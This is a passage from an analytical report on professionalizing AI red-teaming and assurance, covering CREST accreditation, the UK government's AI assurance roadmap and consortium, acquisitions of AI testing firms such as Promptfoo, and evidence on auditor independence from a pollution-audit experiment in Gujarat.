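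Ten firms had obtained the accreditation by 3 September: Closed Door Security, ImmuniWeb, JUMPSEC, Packetlabs, Pentesys, REDSECLABS, Risk Associates, SECNORA, Solusec and Thoropass (Poireault, 2026, *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*). They qualified in about five weeks. They may have been well prepared, as CREST had published its principles in March, but CREST also wanted quick results. Nick Benson, its chief executive, said at the launch that if accreditation took members a few more months "it would not be as meaningful". CREST has told these firms that they can help shape how its AI assurance develops, which gives them some influence over how hard it will be for later firms to qualify.

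The July module isn't about testing AI, but it matters to AI red-teamers because many of them automate their attacks. Zhang and colleagues worried that testers who lean on automated tools would end up only checking the output. CREST requires firms to use AI in a "controlled, authorised and professionally supervised way", which at least makes somebody responsible for the tool. The need for such supervision is growing. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports CREST research from November which found that 81% of firms doing threat-led tests, which imitate a particular attacker, had moved beyond experimenting with AI, although they gave it limited autonomy.

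CREST launched the second scheme, Security Testing of AI, on 25 August. It assesses whether a firm has the expertise, methods, tools and quality controls to test systems built on generative AI, and whether its evidence supports its conclusions. According to *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026), testers have to examine the model's instructions, data sources, memory and plugins, and other systems that act on its output, as well as the model itself. This is close to the combined practice that Sinha and colleagues recommended.

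The scheme is open to firms outside CREST, but Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* notes that applicants must hold CREST's penetration-testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time. A group of psychologists who specialise in testing companion chatbots could therefore not join the scheme unless they also became a penetration-testing firm. Clients could still hire them, but if buyers come to treat Security Testing of AI as the mark of a competent AI tester, the psychologists will look unqualified for work they may do better than any accredited firm. CREST defines its subject as security and doesn't claim to cover every harm, so the risk lies mainly in how buyers interpret the accreditation. The published criteria also don't include independence from the client, though AI evaluators have written their own rules on that.

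### Who would complain?

Unlike employers, exam companies and contest organisers, CREST can discipline a testing firm that it neither employs nor hires. In *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (Poireault, 2026), Benson contrasts the July module with voluntary agreements. He says the accreditation "integrates directly into CREST's existing complaints and discipline processes", so CREST can act against firms that break the rules. An accredited firm could lose a credential that its clients look for, while a signatory that ignores the charter risks some embarrassment.

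This is a gain of the kind Freidson's defence of professions would lead one to look for. Its effect depends on the penalties, which Benson did not describe, and on whether CREST publishes its decisions. A body that depends on its member firms may also hesitate to punish a large one.

The bigger limitation is that a complaints process works only if somebody complains, so it protects clients from bad testers much better than it protects the public from lenient ones. A client will complain if a tester crashes its network, leaks its data or hands in a careless report. But if a firm tests a chatbot gently because it hopes for more work, and reports that it found nothing, the client will be pleased. The chatbot's users lose out, but they never see the report. A rival firm might suspect that the test was lenient but would seldom have evidence.

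CREST could partly make up for this by inspecting a sample of finished tests without waiting for a complaint. The records called for in its charter would make such checks feasible. CREST could also accept complaints from a firm's own staff, who are most likely to know that a manager removed a finding.

Exam boards have even less power. A certifier with a code of ethics, such as ISC2, can in principle expel someone for breaking it. Learn Prompting and Hack The Box mention no such code. The National Research Council noted that codes of conduct could penalise legitimate attackers if the rules are drawn too narrowly. An AI testing code that forbids all unauthorised work would suit a firm with a contract, but an independent researcher could lose a certificate for uninvited testing, the kind of work that developers control least.

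### The caution of 2013 and how much of it still applies

The National Research Council, the operating arm of the US National Academies, wrote its report for the Department of Homeland Security. The committee held three workshops and heard "almost every imaginable point of view". It was cautious because the field was changing quickly and covered too many different jobs to professionalize as a whole. A year later, Spidalieri and Kern (2014) disagreed in *Professionalizing Cybersecurity* and proposed a path to universal standards, arguing that society had come to depend on infrastructure full of weaknesses.

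The Council suggested that examiners cope with rapid change by testing fundamental concepts, updating the content often, and requiring people to renew their certificates. AI examiners need these measures even more. The Council also said that a fast-moving occupation can have a stable core. AI security may already have one, since the danger of letting a system obey instructions from an untrusted source will outlast any particular way of exploiting it. Exams that concentrate on current attacks most need an expiry date, but they mention none.

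The Council's argument against licensing also applies to AI red-teaming. A licensed engineer who approves a bridge can state with some certainty that it will stand under given conditions. The committee found no equivalent knowledge in software security, where an adversary keeps looking for new ways in, and red-teamers can't offer that assurance about a language model either. A law that let only licensed people test AI would lead the public to trust a tester's approval as they trust an engineer's, though testers lack the knowledge to justify that trust.

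Barriers to entry are less of a worry so far, at least for individuals. The National Research Council was particularly concerned about barriers to self-taught hackers, but a $299 exam with no stated prerequisites may give an unknown tester a way in. The council's committee also acknowledged that professionalization could attract people to a field as well as restrict entry. Its concern about restriction applies better to ISC2's experience rule and CREST's insistence on penetration-testing accreditation. These requirements would become a serious barrier if buyers or governments made them compulsory, as the British government might be tempted to do with its own certification plans. The council thought it could be wiser to encourage credentials than to require them while a field was young, and that still seems right.

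The committee found that digital forensics, the recovery of evidence from computers for use in court, was the only part of cybersecurity where the case for professionalizing was compelling and widely accepted. The expertise was narrow, and the law already laid down procedures. Security testing of business applications that use AI could become the equivalent in red-teaming, because the client is known, the system has boundaries, and a successful attack is usually easy to demonstrate. Tests of how a chatbot affects lonely or confused people over several months have none of these features, so an exam in them now would be based mostly on the examiner's guesses.

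Even in forensics, two federal agencies disagreed about certification. One wanted all its experts certified to make them more credible in court. The other discouraged certification because a capable expert might fail an exam, and an opposing lawyer could use the failure to discredit their testimony. Once credentials are common, an AI developer could similarly respond to an embarrassing finding from a student or a local election official by pointing out that the person has none, and avoid discussing whether the finding is correct.

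The Council also wanted a compelling argument that a proposed measure would remedy each deficiency in the workforce. The new exams do worst on this criterion. Apart from ISC2's section on governance, ethics and compliance, the three syllabuses list nothing that would fill red-teamers' gaps in language, culture, history and law. The exams would produce more people who can carry out a prompt injection, and employers may well need them. But the other gaps would remain, and employers would have less reason to notice them.

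## The United Kingdom's attempt to build an AI assurance profession

Exam companies and CREST offer credentials to people and firms that already do the work, whereas the British government is trying to create a profession of AI assurance that includes red-teaming. In Wilensky's typical sequence, practitioners first open schools and form associations, and state recognition and a code of ethics come last. Britain has reversed much of this order. A government department started the process and asked for a code of ethics within a year. Courses are still missing. "There's no university course for this", a practitioner says in *Where will AI assurance skills come from*, an article from the accountants' institute ICAEW.

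### The roadmap of September 2025

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* on 3 September 2025. The roadmap counts 524 companies in the British AI assurance market and puts their gross value added in 2024 at £1.01 billion. Gross value added is the value of what firms produce, minus the cost of the goods and services they use up in producing it. DSIT thinks the market's gross value added could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if Britain removes the barriers to widespread AI adoption.

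That would take growth of about 30% a year for eleven years. Sue Daley of techUK, the technology companies' trade association, spoke of slower growth, six-fold over a decade, or about 20% a year. Her statement appears in BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, which also repeats the £18.8 billion figure. Both forecasts depend on the removal of barriers, and neither is much use for planning how many testers the country will need.

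Groves and colleagues cite an estimate that only around 80 of the 524 companies specialise in AI assurance. DSIT most wants to help third-party firms, which it says make up a relatively small portion of the market. But it describes these firms as selling tailored services to companies that lack the skills in-house, so many of them are second-party testers in the stricter sense, because their clients pay for the tests.

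DSIT named four barriers to the growth of these firms:

- **Quality.** Buyers have no standard benchmark for judging a provider, as the law firm Wiggin (2025) explains.
- **Skills.** Few people combine the technical, legal, ethical and sector knowledge that the work requires, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026).
- **Information.** Providers need details of a system that its owner may not want to share.
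- **Innovation.** Britain has too few places where people can develop new testing methods together, according to BABL AI's *UK Roadmap Targets Quality, Skills, and Innovation*, a summary by a company that audits AI systems.

In response, DSIT promised a skills framework, a fund for new assurance methods in eight industrial sectors, and a consortium to work towards a profession. It also assigned the information problem to the consortium.

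### Certifying people before firms

To raise quality, DSIT considered supporting the certification or registration of individuals, the certification of assurance processes, or the accreditation of firms, and it chose the first. Burges Salmon's *Trusted third party AI assurance DSIT roadmap*, another law firm's summary, explains that DSIT wants to build professional capacity and voluntary standards now, and is keeping the other two options open for when the industry has developed.

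There is a good argument for this order. Nobody can certify a process until people agree on what it should be, and an inspector needs a standard to accredit a firm against. Much of AI testing has neither an agreed process nor a standard. An individual can at least demonstrate knowledge that will stay useful as methods change, such as the basic statistics and probability that Dan Howl of BCS, the chartered institute for IT, mentions in the ICAEW article.

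The disadvantage of certifying individuals is that testers seldom control the conditions of their work. If a firm accepts a two-day contract to test a medical chatbot, a certified tester still has only two days. Rules for firms could require them to turn such a contract down. Without those rules, a tester who objects has to persuade their employer.

Other organisations are acting before DSIT's later stages. CREST already accredits firms that test AI systems. UKAS, the national accreditation body, is developing a scheme for organisations that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. These schemes may settle some of the questions before DSIT returns to its other two options.

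### A consortium with one year

In June 2026 DSIT launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium for an initial term of one year and put BCS in charge. Emma McGuigan, a BCS fellow, chairs it, and BCS's chief executive, Sharron Gunn, is vice-chair. The other member organisations are UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory (which is responsible for measurement), the Chartered Quality Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society. The consortium's two independent experts, Adam Leon Smith and Wendy Hall, are also BCS fellows. The core members do not include any red-teaming firm or testers' association.

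BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* sets out five workstreams, each with a first-year deliverable. The last column of the table gives a question each workstream raises for red-teamers.

| Workstream | Due in the first year | Question for red-teamers |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | A framework of skills and competencies | Does knowing how to attack a system count as a competence of its own? |
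| Ethics and registration | A voluntary code of ethics and a process for registering | Must a registered tester refuse a scope that is too narrow? |
| Information access | A statement of what assurance providers need to see | Can a tester ask for a model without its safeguards? |
| Data standards and international fit | Recommendations on data standards and on alignment with other countries | Will an American developer recognise a British registration? |
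| Building the profession | Recommendations on growth and on the route to formal recognition | Can a developer's own testers join? |

The consortium does not appear to have published any of these yet, though it has until June 2027. In *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (Buckley, 2026), a techUK programme manager wrote on 30 November that delivery of the roadmap was "well underway". The only completed step she mentions is the National Physical Laboratory's launch of a Centre for AI Measurement, which is meant to give testers more reliable ways to measure what a system does.

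The plan has so far survived a change of government. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, merged DSIT into a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (Royal Society, *Changes to government science department*). The government's website now labels the roadmap as a publication of the previous government. But in September Emma Logan, BCS's deputy president, told a conference in Edinburgh that BCS was leading the consortium and helping to build the foundations of an "emerging profession" (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*). Neither Logan nor Buckley mentioned any change to the consortium's tasks. Both their organisations have a stake in the plan, however, so a public commitment from the new ministers would be better evidence that it will continue beyond its first year.

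### Who gains from a register

BCS had an interest in this outcome before it got the job. When the roadmap came out, BCS said that its recommendations "feature throughout" the document. BCS also offers its members professional registration and chartered status, and it has recommended requiring registration for every public-sector technology role, as the Engineering Council reports. If AI assurance becomes a registered profession, BCS is an obvious candidate to keep the register. That would fit Larson's analysis, with an association first defining a competence and then gaining members by certifying it.

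BCS is still a reasonable choice to run the consortium, since a body with no experience of codes and registers would probably do it worse. In a survey of BCS members that Logan described, four out of five said they would like recognised ethical training or certification in AI. But people who join a professional body are more likely than others to value credentials, so the survey can't show what testers outside BCS think.

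The consortium writing the profession's rules also has to promote the profession. BCS's *AI assurance leading the AI profession responsibly* says the consortium will "advocate for the AI assurance profession and its adoption". A promoter wants many members and clients, and strict rules tend to reduce both. If the code requires registered testers to publish serious findings, for instance, some companies will hire unregistered ones.

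techUK leads an advisory group meant to bring the views of companies that build, buy and deploy AI into every workstream. Leaving these companies out would be a mistake, because they know which documents exist and what a tester could realistically see. However, members of the new profession will also be testing these companies' systems. The Ada Lovelace Institute has the clearest record among the core members of studying AI on the public's behalf, and it had already published a warning about who sets the standards.

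### What fifteen practitioners said

The warning comes from *Going pro?*, which the institute published in July 2025 with the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit. Groves and colleagues held their fifteen interviews from November 2024 to February 2025, and asked what assurance is for and what it would need to work well.

Interviewees agreed that an assurance team needs three areas of competence. The first is the technology, including data science and statistics. The second is law and policy, including the ability to turn a legal requirement into a technical specification. The third is how companies manage risk, partly so that the team recognises when helping a client prepare for an audit would compromise its independence as the client's auditor. Hardly anyone expected one person to have all three. Interviewees preferred a team of specialists to a group of generalists,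 although Groves and colleagues point out that firms may struggle to afford the extra staff.

Interviewees agreed less when they described the work itself. Several with a background in fields such as finance thought "audit" had a specific regulatory meaning and that nobody should use it loosely, while others found it a convenient word for explaining their services to clients. Many said they evaluated systems but meant different things by it. Groves and colleagues found no coherent set of activities to call AI assurance.

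The work also varies with the system being tested. People who test older predictive models, such as those that rank job applicants, have fairly settled methods for finding bias. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so its testers need to know how to design prompts and check whether small changes in wording alter the result. One interviewee said the methods for evaluating agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. Someone who qualified on chatbots would have a lot to learn before testing an agent, and a certificate that did not distinguish between the two would mislead buyers.

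Interviewees agreed most strongly on the need for common standards. With a written standard, a client knows what to provide, a buyer can compare two systems, and an auditor can defend an unwelcome conclusion by pointing to a rule that somebody else wrote. But many disliked the existing standards. ISO/IEC 42001 covers whether a company has certain procedures but barely covers how well they work. One auditor said a company could comply by doing very little or an enormous amount.

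A precise standard can fail too. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools and specifies a measure called the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. One interviewee objected that this measure ignores accuracy. A tool that picked applicants at random would score well but be useless. Some interviewees still thought an imperfect standard was worth having because it gets companies used to being examined. Others feared that even a short period of box-ticking would ruin the profession's credibility.

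There was little agreement on who should write the standards. People from several organisations suggested that their own was best placed to do it, and many said the same about certifying professionals. They may well have been sincere, since people tend to think their own expertise matters most, but it means that leaving the decision to experts would start a dispute over which experts should decide. DSIT's consortium includes some of the competing organisations, and UKAS, the accreditor one interviewee preferred, is a member. Its members may not agree on who should certify testers.

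Interviewees mostly favoured certification but saw several risks. Experienced people have little reason to take an exam, and if only newcomers take it, the certificate becomes a sign of inexperience. Clients may not know which certificates require real skill, and the public may misunderstand them too. Groves and colleagues cite a British survey in which 53% of respondents wrongly believed AI tools must be certified before they go on sale, and a register of approved professionals could easily reinforce that belief.

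Fifteen interviews can show the range of disagreement but not how common each view is. Groves and colleagues acknowledge that their interviewees had different and possibly conflicting interests. Some interviewees sell audits or train auditors and would profit from a larger profession. The groups the researchers set out to interview did not include clients or people harmed by an AI system, who might have put less emphasis on credentials and more on what happens after a bad result.

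### Red-teamers inside a larger occupation

Red-teaming is one of several assurance practices, so red-teamers would be specialists in an occupation that others have defined. techUK expects certification to start with AI auditing, which it calls the most mature part of the market. If it starts there, auditors will shape the first exams, which may then favour checking systems against set criteria over looking for failures the criteria don't cover.

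This could affect how much red-teaming companies buy. If an auditor's checklist asks only whether a company has red-teamed its product, a company that paid for one afternoon of testing can answer yes, and so can one that paid for six months. Demand would then move towards the cheapest test. A better checklist would ask how long the testers had, what access they got, which harms they looked for and what the company did about the findings. Auditors would need red-teamers' help to judge the answers. In Abbott's terms, auditors would have jurisdiction over whether a system is trustworthy, and red-teamers would supply evidence, as a laboratory supplies results to a doctor.

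A separate track for red-teamers would give them more control. Groves and colleagues recommend modular certification, and one interviewee suggested tracks for technical testing, risk management and legal evaluation. Security-minded red-teamers would easily fit the technical testing track, but a linguist who tests how a model responds to dialect would not fit any track well, even though interviewees said that teams need social scientists. Groves and colleagues give the example of a sociologist who understands how bias works in housing markets and can therefore design a fairness test for a system that allocates homes. The consortium could add this kind of knowledge to its skills framework as a fourth competence. If it includes only the three competences that interviewees agreed on, the framework will have the same gap as the new security exams.

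The code of ethics could help red-teamers most when someone asks them to drop a finding. BCS wants it to cover behaviour, independence and accountability, and suggests a professional register as a likely way to show who follows it. Logan told her audience that professionals sometimes have to challenge something "even if doing so is awkward". But a voluntary register does little to constrain anyone who can find work without it. Two people interviewed by Groves and colleagues wanted regulators to enforce professional rules, which would require powers the consortium does not have.

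It is also unclear whether the code would cover testers employed by developers. techUK's *Department for Science, Technology and Innovation Launches Trusted third-party AI Assurance roadmap* (2025) notes that the plan focuses on independent companies rather than internal assurance. BCS has since described internal assurance as part of the government's ambition, and the consortium's fifth workstream will consider how internal and independent assurance relate. In-house red-teamers probably need a professional code more than consultants with many clients do, because they depend on a single employer that may be pressing to launch.

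The work on information access may be the most useful part of the plan for red-teamers. If it produces a recognised list of what a proper test requires, a firm could show it to a client who offers only a demonstration account. But the guidelines are for companies that commission assurance, so they would do little for a researcher who tests a model uninvited. Britain also could not easily apply them to the most advanced systems, most of which come from companies based in the United States and China.

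### Growth and accountability

The government's economic case is that companies and the public will adopt AI faster if they trust it, and that independent assurance gives them a reason to. The government also argues that Britain can build an assurance industry on its existing strength in professional services and sell assurance abroad. Feryal Clark, the minister who introduced the roadmap, wrote that it would help drive growth and make Britain attractive to businesses that want to adopt AI.

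The accountability case for assurance is that, for the sake of the people who bear the risk, somebody other than the developer should be able to find out whether a system is safe and have something done if it isn't. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in the country's arrangements for AI safety. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists among them the lack of independent verification of safety claims and the lack of legal powers to access models, require incident reports and stop a deployment. The committee praises the AI Security Institute but points out that it is not a regulator and that developers cooperate with it voluntarily.

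The two cases overlap considerably. The committee itself thinks Britain could become a leading exporter of AI assurance. Incompetent testers are bad for trade and dangerous to the public, and many faults are both commercial and safety problems. Groves and colleagues give the example of a model that reads medical scans and misses cancer in older women. The hospital does not want to buy it, patients need protection from it, and the developer would lose sales if the fault became known. Assurance firms can sell tests for that kind of fault without help from the law.

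They conflict when a fault does not hurt the company that pays for the test. A companion chatbot that keeps lonely users talking for hours may be doing exactly what its owner wants, and a tester who hopes for repeat business may not mention it. The assurance market could grow quickly as firms sold more tests to satisfied clients, while the harm went unreported. Gross value added would still rise, because it measures what assurance firms produce, regardless of what they find.

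The growth and accountability cases also conflict when a test result is bad. If testers conclude that a system is unsafe and a hospital cancels its order, the test has worked from the accountability point of view, but adoption falls. Supporters of the growth case can reply that a scandal would reduce adoption more than a cancelled order, and that nobody will trust testers who never fail a system. That argument is persuasive over ten years, but may be less so to a minister who has promised growth before the next election, or to a firm that has to pay its staff this month.

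Groves and colleagues use the car industry to illustrate how much a market can achieve by itself. Volvo introduced the three-point seatbelt in 1959, gave up its patent rights and ran crash tests to show that the belt worked. Customers rewarded Volvo because it could advertise its safety record. Other manufacturers adopted the belt, and governments later made seatbelts compulsory. Volkswagen installed software that made its diesel cars appear cleaner during emissions tests than they were on the road. Its customers did not breathe most of the exhaust and could not measure it, and it took a public body with legal powers, the American environmental regulator, to expose the company in 2015. The harms of AI that fall on outsiders are more like the pollution from Volkswagen's cars.

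Interviewees disagreed about whether client demand would be enough to support the profession. Nearly all of them thought a professional industry would give businesses more confidence to adopt AI, but two thought businesses had too little incentive to buy assurance without regulation and liability. Groves and colleagues also cite evidence that demand for third-party assurance has lagged behind supply, which is a problem for a plan that begins by training more suppliers. One interviewee, however, complained that the European Union's audit rules for large online platforms were so demanding that the work had mostly gone to the Big Four accounting firms. Small red-teaming companies could lose out in the same way if Britain made assurance compulsory on terms that only large firms could meet.

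Buckley describes techUK's preferred system as two kinds of infrastructure that strengthen each other. Professional infrastructure covers skills, certification, standards and ethics in practice, and accountability infrastructure covers procurement, insurance, incident reporting and liability. The consortium's workstreams are mostly about professional infrastructure. Procurement may be the quickest way to start on accountability, since most organisations that run essential services buy their AI and could ask for a red-team report before they sign. The government is also a large buyer and could set the terms of such reports in its own contracts without a new law.

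## Commercial testing firms and who pays them

Hospitals and banks can already buy red-team reports on their chatbots. Some firms sell a one-off test, in which their staff attack the system for a few weeks and write up what they found. Others sell software that repeats automated attacks whenever the customer changes the system. Many also sell guardrails, which filter out dangerous inputs and outputs while the system is running. Gray Swan, which runs the public competitions, offers one product for continuous testing and another for protection, according to Agent Security Index's product directory, *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026).

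Buyers have little information for comparing these firms. Of the six commercial platforms in the directory, only Enkrypt AI publishes its prices, which range from a free plan to $1,499 a month before custom deals. Attack counts are also hard to compare because there is no agreed definition of a single attack. Otto (2026) reports in *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode, adding AI observability and testing* that Dreadnode's platform runs more than 100 known attack methods, but the directory lists 70 "attack strategies" and 600 "transforms".

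### Promptfoo and its sale to OpenAI

Ian Webster was leading a team that built AI products at Discord, a chat service with 200 million users, when he noticed that ordinary security scanners could not test for problems such as prompt injection. He wrote his own tool on nights and weekends and gave it away, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. In 2024 he and Michael D'Angelo founded Promptfoo, which sold a paid version alongside the free one. Buyers include retailers, telecoms companies and financial institutions (Chowdhry, 2025, *Promptfoo*).

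According to Insight Partners, one of Promptfoo's investors, the company's software automates attacks through the same chat window or programming interface that a customer's users have, and refines the attacks that succeed. It can also use the weaknesses it finds to create guardrails, according to Sacra, an investment research firm. A bank that runs Promptfoo on its own chatbot is still doing first-party testing, because its own staff choose the targets and read the results.

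Promptfoo grew very fast. In July 2025, Webster and D'Angelo's *Promptfoo Raises $18.4M Series A to Build the Definitive AI Security Stack* reported that its users included over 125,000 developers and more than 30 companies in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. Eight months later, their *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* reported 350,000 developers and teams at more than a quarter of the Fortune 500, though the Fortune 500 figure may include teams that use only the free tool. Promptfoo had 23 employees.

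OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it was buying Promptfoo and would build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for creating and running AI agents. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reports that the companies did not disclose the terms.

Webster and D'Angelo promised that Promptfoo would remain open source, that the team would go on serving its customers, and that the tool would "continue to support a diverse range of providers and models". OpenAI promised to keep building the open-source project but did not mention other developers' models.

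Before its sale to OpenAI, Promptfoo published *Foundation Model Security Reports* on models from Google, Microsoft and DeepSeek, and encouraged readers to compare the results. Neither company committed to continuing these reports, and Promptfoo's tool can support rivals' models without anyone publishing the test results. If the reports do continue, readers will have to decide how much to trust a bad score for Google from an OpenAI subsidiary.

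OpenAI seems to have kept its promise about the free tool so far. In November Agent Security Index found it still under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the code, with a new release two weeks earlier. In June OpenAI (2026) told customers that it was winding down Evals, its own testing tool, and recommended Promptfoo instead. Customers managed Evals on OpenAI's platform, but they can keep Promptfoo's tests with their own code and choose which provider's model to run them on. This seems inconsistent with a plan to lock customers in, at least for now.

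### Who else is buying

Other AI testing firms have also been acquired, mostly by security companies. The dates for SPLX and Enkrypt AI come from Agent Security Index, and those for Dreadnode and Fiddler come from Otto.

| Announced | Firm | What it sells | Buyer | Buyer's main business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 November 2025 | SPLX | Red-teaming of AI assistants and agents | Zscaler | Security |
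| 9 March 2026 | Promptfoo | Automated red-teaming and evaluation | OpenAI | AI models |
| 4 August 2026 | Enkrypt AI | Red-teaming of agents, guardrails | Anaconda | Software for data scientists |
| 2 November 2026 | Dreadnode | Automated attacks on models and agents before release | CrowdStrike | Security |
| 2 November 2026 | Fiddler AI | Evaluation and monitoring of agents | CrowdStrike | Security |

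CrowdStrike expects its two deals to close in the last quarter of its 2027 financial year. It did not say what it would pay, but Otto cites a *Wall Street Journal* report of $95 million for Dreadnode and $400 million for Fiddler, whose product mainly monitors agents after release. Two prices are too few to establish a market rate, but they fit the views of CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, who called safety "the bigger opportunity", meaning that companies could run AI at full speed with a human in control.

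### What a new owner changes

CrowdStrike has no frontier model to protect from Dreadnode's findings, but it does sell defences, and a company that sells both tests and defences earns more from faults that its defences can block. Its testers might exaggerate the danger of prompt injection, which it sells a product to counter, and spend little time on harms that its products don't address, such as a companion chatbot that leaves lonely people worse off. This bias shifts attention between faults rather than making every report kinder, so it is harder for a reader to notice.

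OpenAI's purchase raises a more familiar worry, that one company will supply the platform, the test and the record of the test. OpenAI plans to build automated red-teaming into Frontier and to add reports that help customers document their testing for compliance. Companies that would otherwise have done no testing may now do some, which is a real gain. But if the list of attacks omits a weakness specific to OpenAI's models, the record will still look complete.

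Sacra's *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition* argues that Promptfoo is more at risk of losing customers' trust than of losing compatibility. Its software still works with models from Anthropic, Google, Mistral and many others, but a company that uses several of them may prefer a neutral supplier. Sacra suggests SPLX as one alternative, though SPLX had agreed to join Zscaler four months before OpenAI announced that it was acquiring Promptfoo. Zscaler is at least neutral between model developers, but neutral firms that are also independent of any larger company are getting harder to find.

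Like OpenAI, NVIDIA, Tencent and Microsoft develop AI models and own popular testing tools. Measured by the stars that programmers give to projects they like on GitHub, a code-sharing site, the three most popular free tools in Agent Security Index are OpenAI's Promptfoo, NVIDIA's garak and Tencent's A.I.G. Microsoft's PyRIT is fifth. The most popular tool from a government body, the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, is sixth, with about an eighth as many stars as Promptfoo.

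The open licence limits what any of these owners can do, because anyone who distrusts OpenAI can start a separate version of Promptfoo, though somebody would have to pay to maintain it. A sale also doesn't change who commissions the test. A bank using Promptfoo's paid service still chooses and pays for it, as it would have before March 2026.

### When the client picks the tester

A testing firm that wants a client to hire it again can be lenient without taking a bribe or lying, and the client may never have to ask. The firm can agree to a shorter test, leave an awkward feature out of the scope, or rate a fault "medium" that it would have rated "high" for a one-time client.

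A testing firm may be tempted to play down a serious flaw to keep a client. Suppose a firm has revenue of £5 million a year, £1 million of it from the maker of a medical chatbot. A month before the chatbot's launch, the firm's testers discover that it sometimes recommends unsafe doses. The firm makes £400,000 a year from this client after the cost of the work and hopes to keep it for three more years, so losing the client would mean losing £1.2 million.

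- **A harsh report** raises the chance that the client leaves by 30 percentage points. The expected loss is 0.30 × £1.2 million = £360,000.
- **A soft report** carries a 5% chance that someone later traces an injury back to the weak test, which would cost the firm £3 million in lost business. The expected loss is 0.05 × £3 million = £150,000.

Financially, the soft report leaves the firm £210,000 better off. The harsh report becomes cheaper if the chance of exposure rises above 12%, or if the client accounts for a smaller share of the firm's revenue. If the client brought in 1% of revenue on the same terms, only £18,000 would be at risk, which is too little to make softening the report worthwhile.

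Plenty of testers would write the harsh report anyway, because they care about the patients or would be ashamed not to, but they would do so at their employer's expense, and their employer would know. The arithmetic suggests two remedies, stopping the client from dismissing the tester and making exposure more likely. An experiment in India tested both.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the most polluting plants in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, have had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the regulator. Private firms audit one class of these plants, and *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied how truthfully these auditors reported.

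The auditors already worked under many of the rules that reformers want for AI testers. Each team of four needed degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, and had to renew its certification every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm had to stop auditing a plant after three years. The regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports. But the plants hired and paid the auditors, and hardly anyone checked their work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000. For 24,000 rupees, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements.

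With the regulator's help, Duflo and colleagues divided 473 plants at random into two groups of nearly equal size for the audits of 2009 and 2010. One group carried on as before. For the other, they changed four things:

1. **Assignment.** They allocated an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. **Payment.** Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
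3. **Re-checks.** Engineering colleges measured the same pollutants again for a random 20% of the readings, without warning and typically ten days after the audit.
4. **Bonuses.** In the second year only, pay ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on how closely an auditor's readings had matched the re-checks.

Towards the end, the colleges also re-checked some plants under the old rules so that the researchers could compare the two groups. For airborne dust, auditors under the old rules reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, while the re-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as legal.

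The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%, though suspiciously many dust readings still fell just below the limit. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution where the new rules applied. This is the most important finding for anyone designing a profession, because equally qualified auditors told the truth more often when their income no longer depended on pleasing the plant.

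About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also lower in the reformed group than in the comparison group, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

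The way the regulator punished plants probably explains that pattern. When a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, the regulator usually ordered or threatened closure, or had the plant's electricity cut off, but it rarely did so for a small excess. The plants that cleaned up were the ones most likely to be punished if their pollution was reported honestly.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package and cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had some effect of their own. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor could pocket a higher fee if nobody re-checked the readings, and re-checks would achieve little if a lenient auditor could still attract clients. They estimate that the reform cost roughly $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits, but call these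 numbers far from definitive.

Gujarat's regulator made the reform permanent. In 2015 it issued guidelines that require random assignment, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. 3ie's *Improved Gujarat's third-party environmental audit norms* reports that the new scheme also includes a preset fee and re-checks.

### Financial auditing after Enron

American lawmakers chose a different remedy for company accounts after Enron, an energy company, collapsed in a 2001 accounting scandal. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put the auditors of listed companies under a non-profit corporation that decides who may audit, investigates misconduct and sets fines. The following year the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audit. Three of the commission's former chairmen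 had also wanted to make companies change auditors regularly, but the proposal failed, and companies still chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues, who summarise these measures, knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

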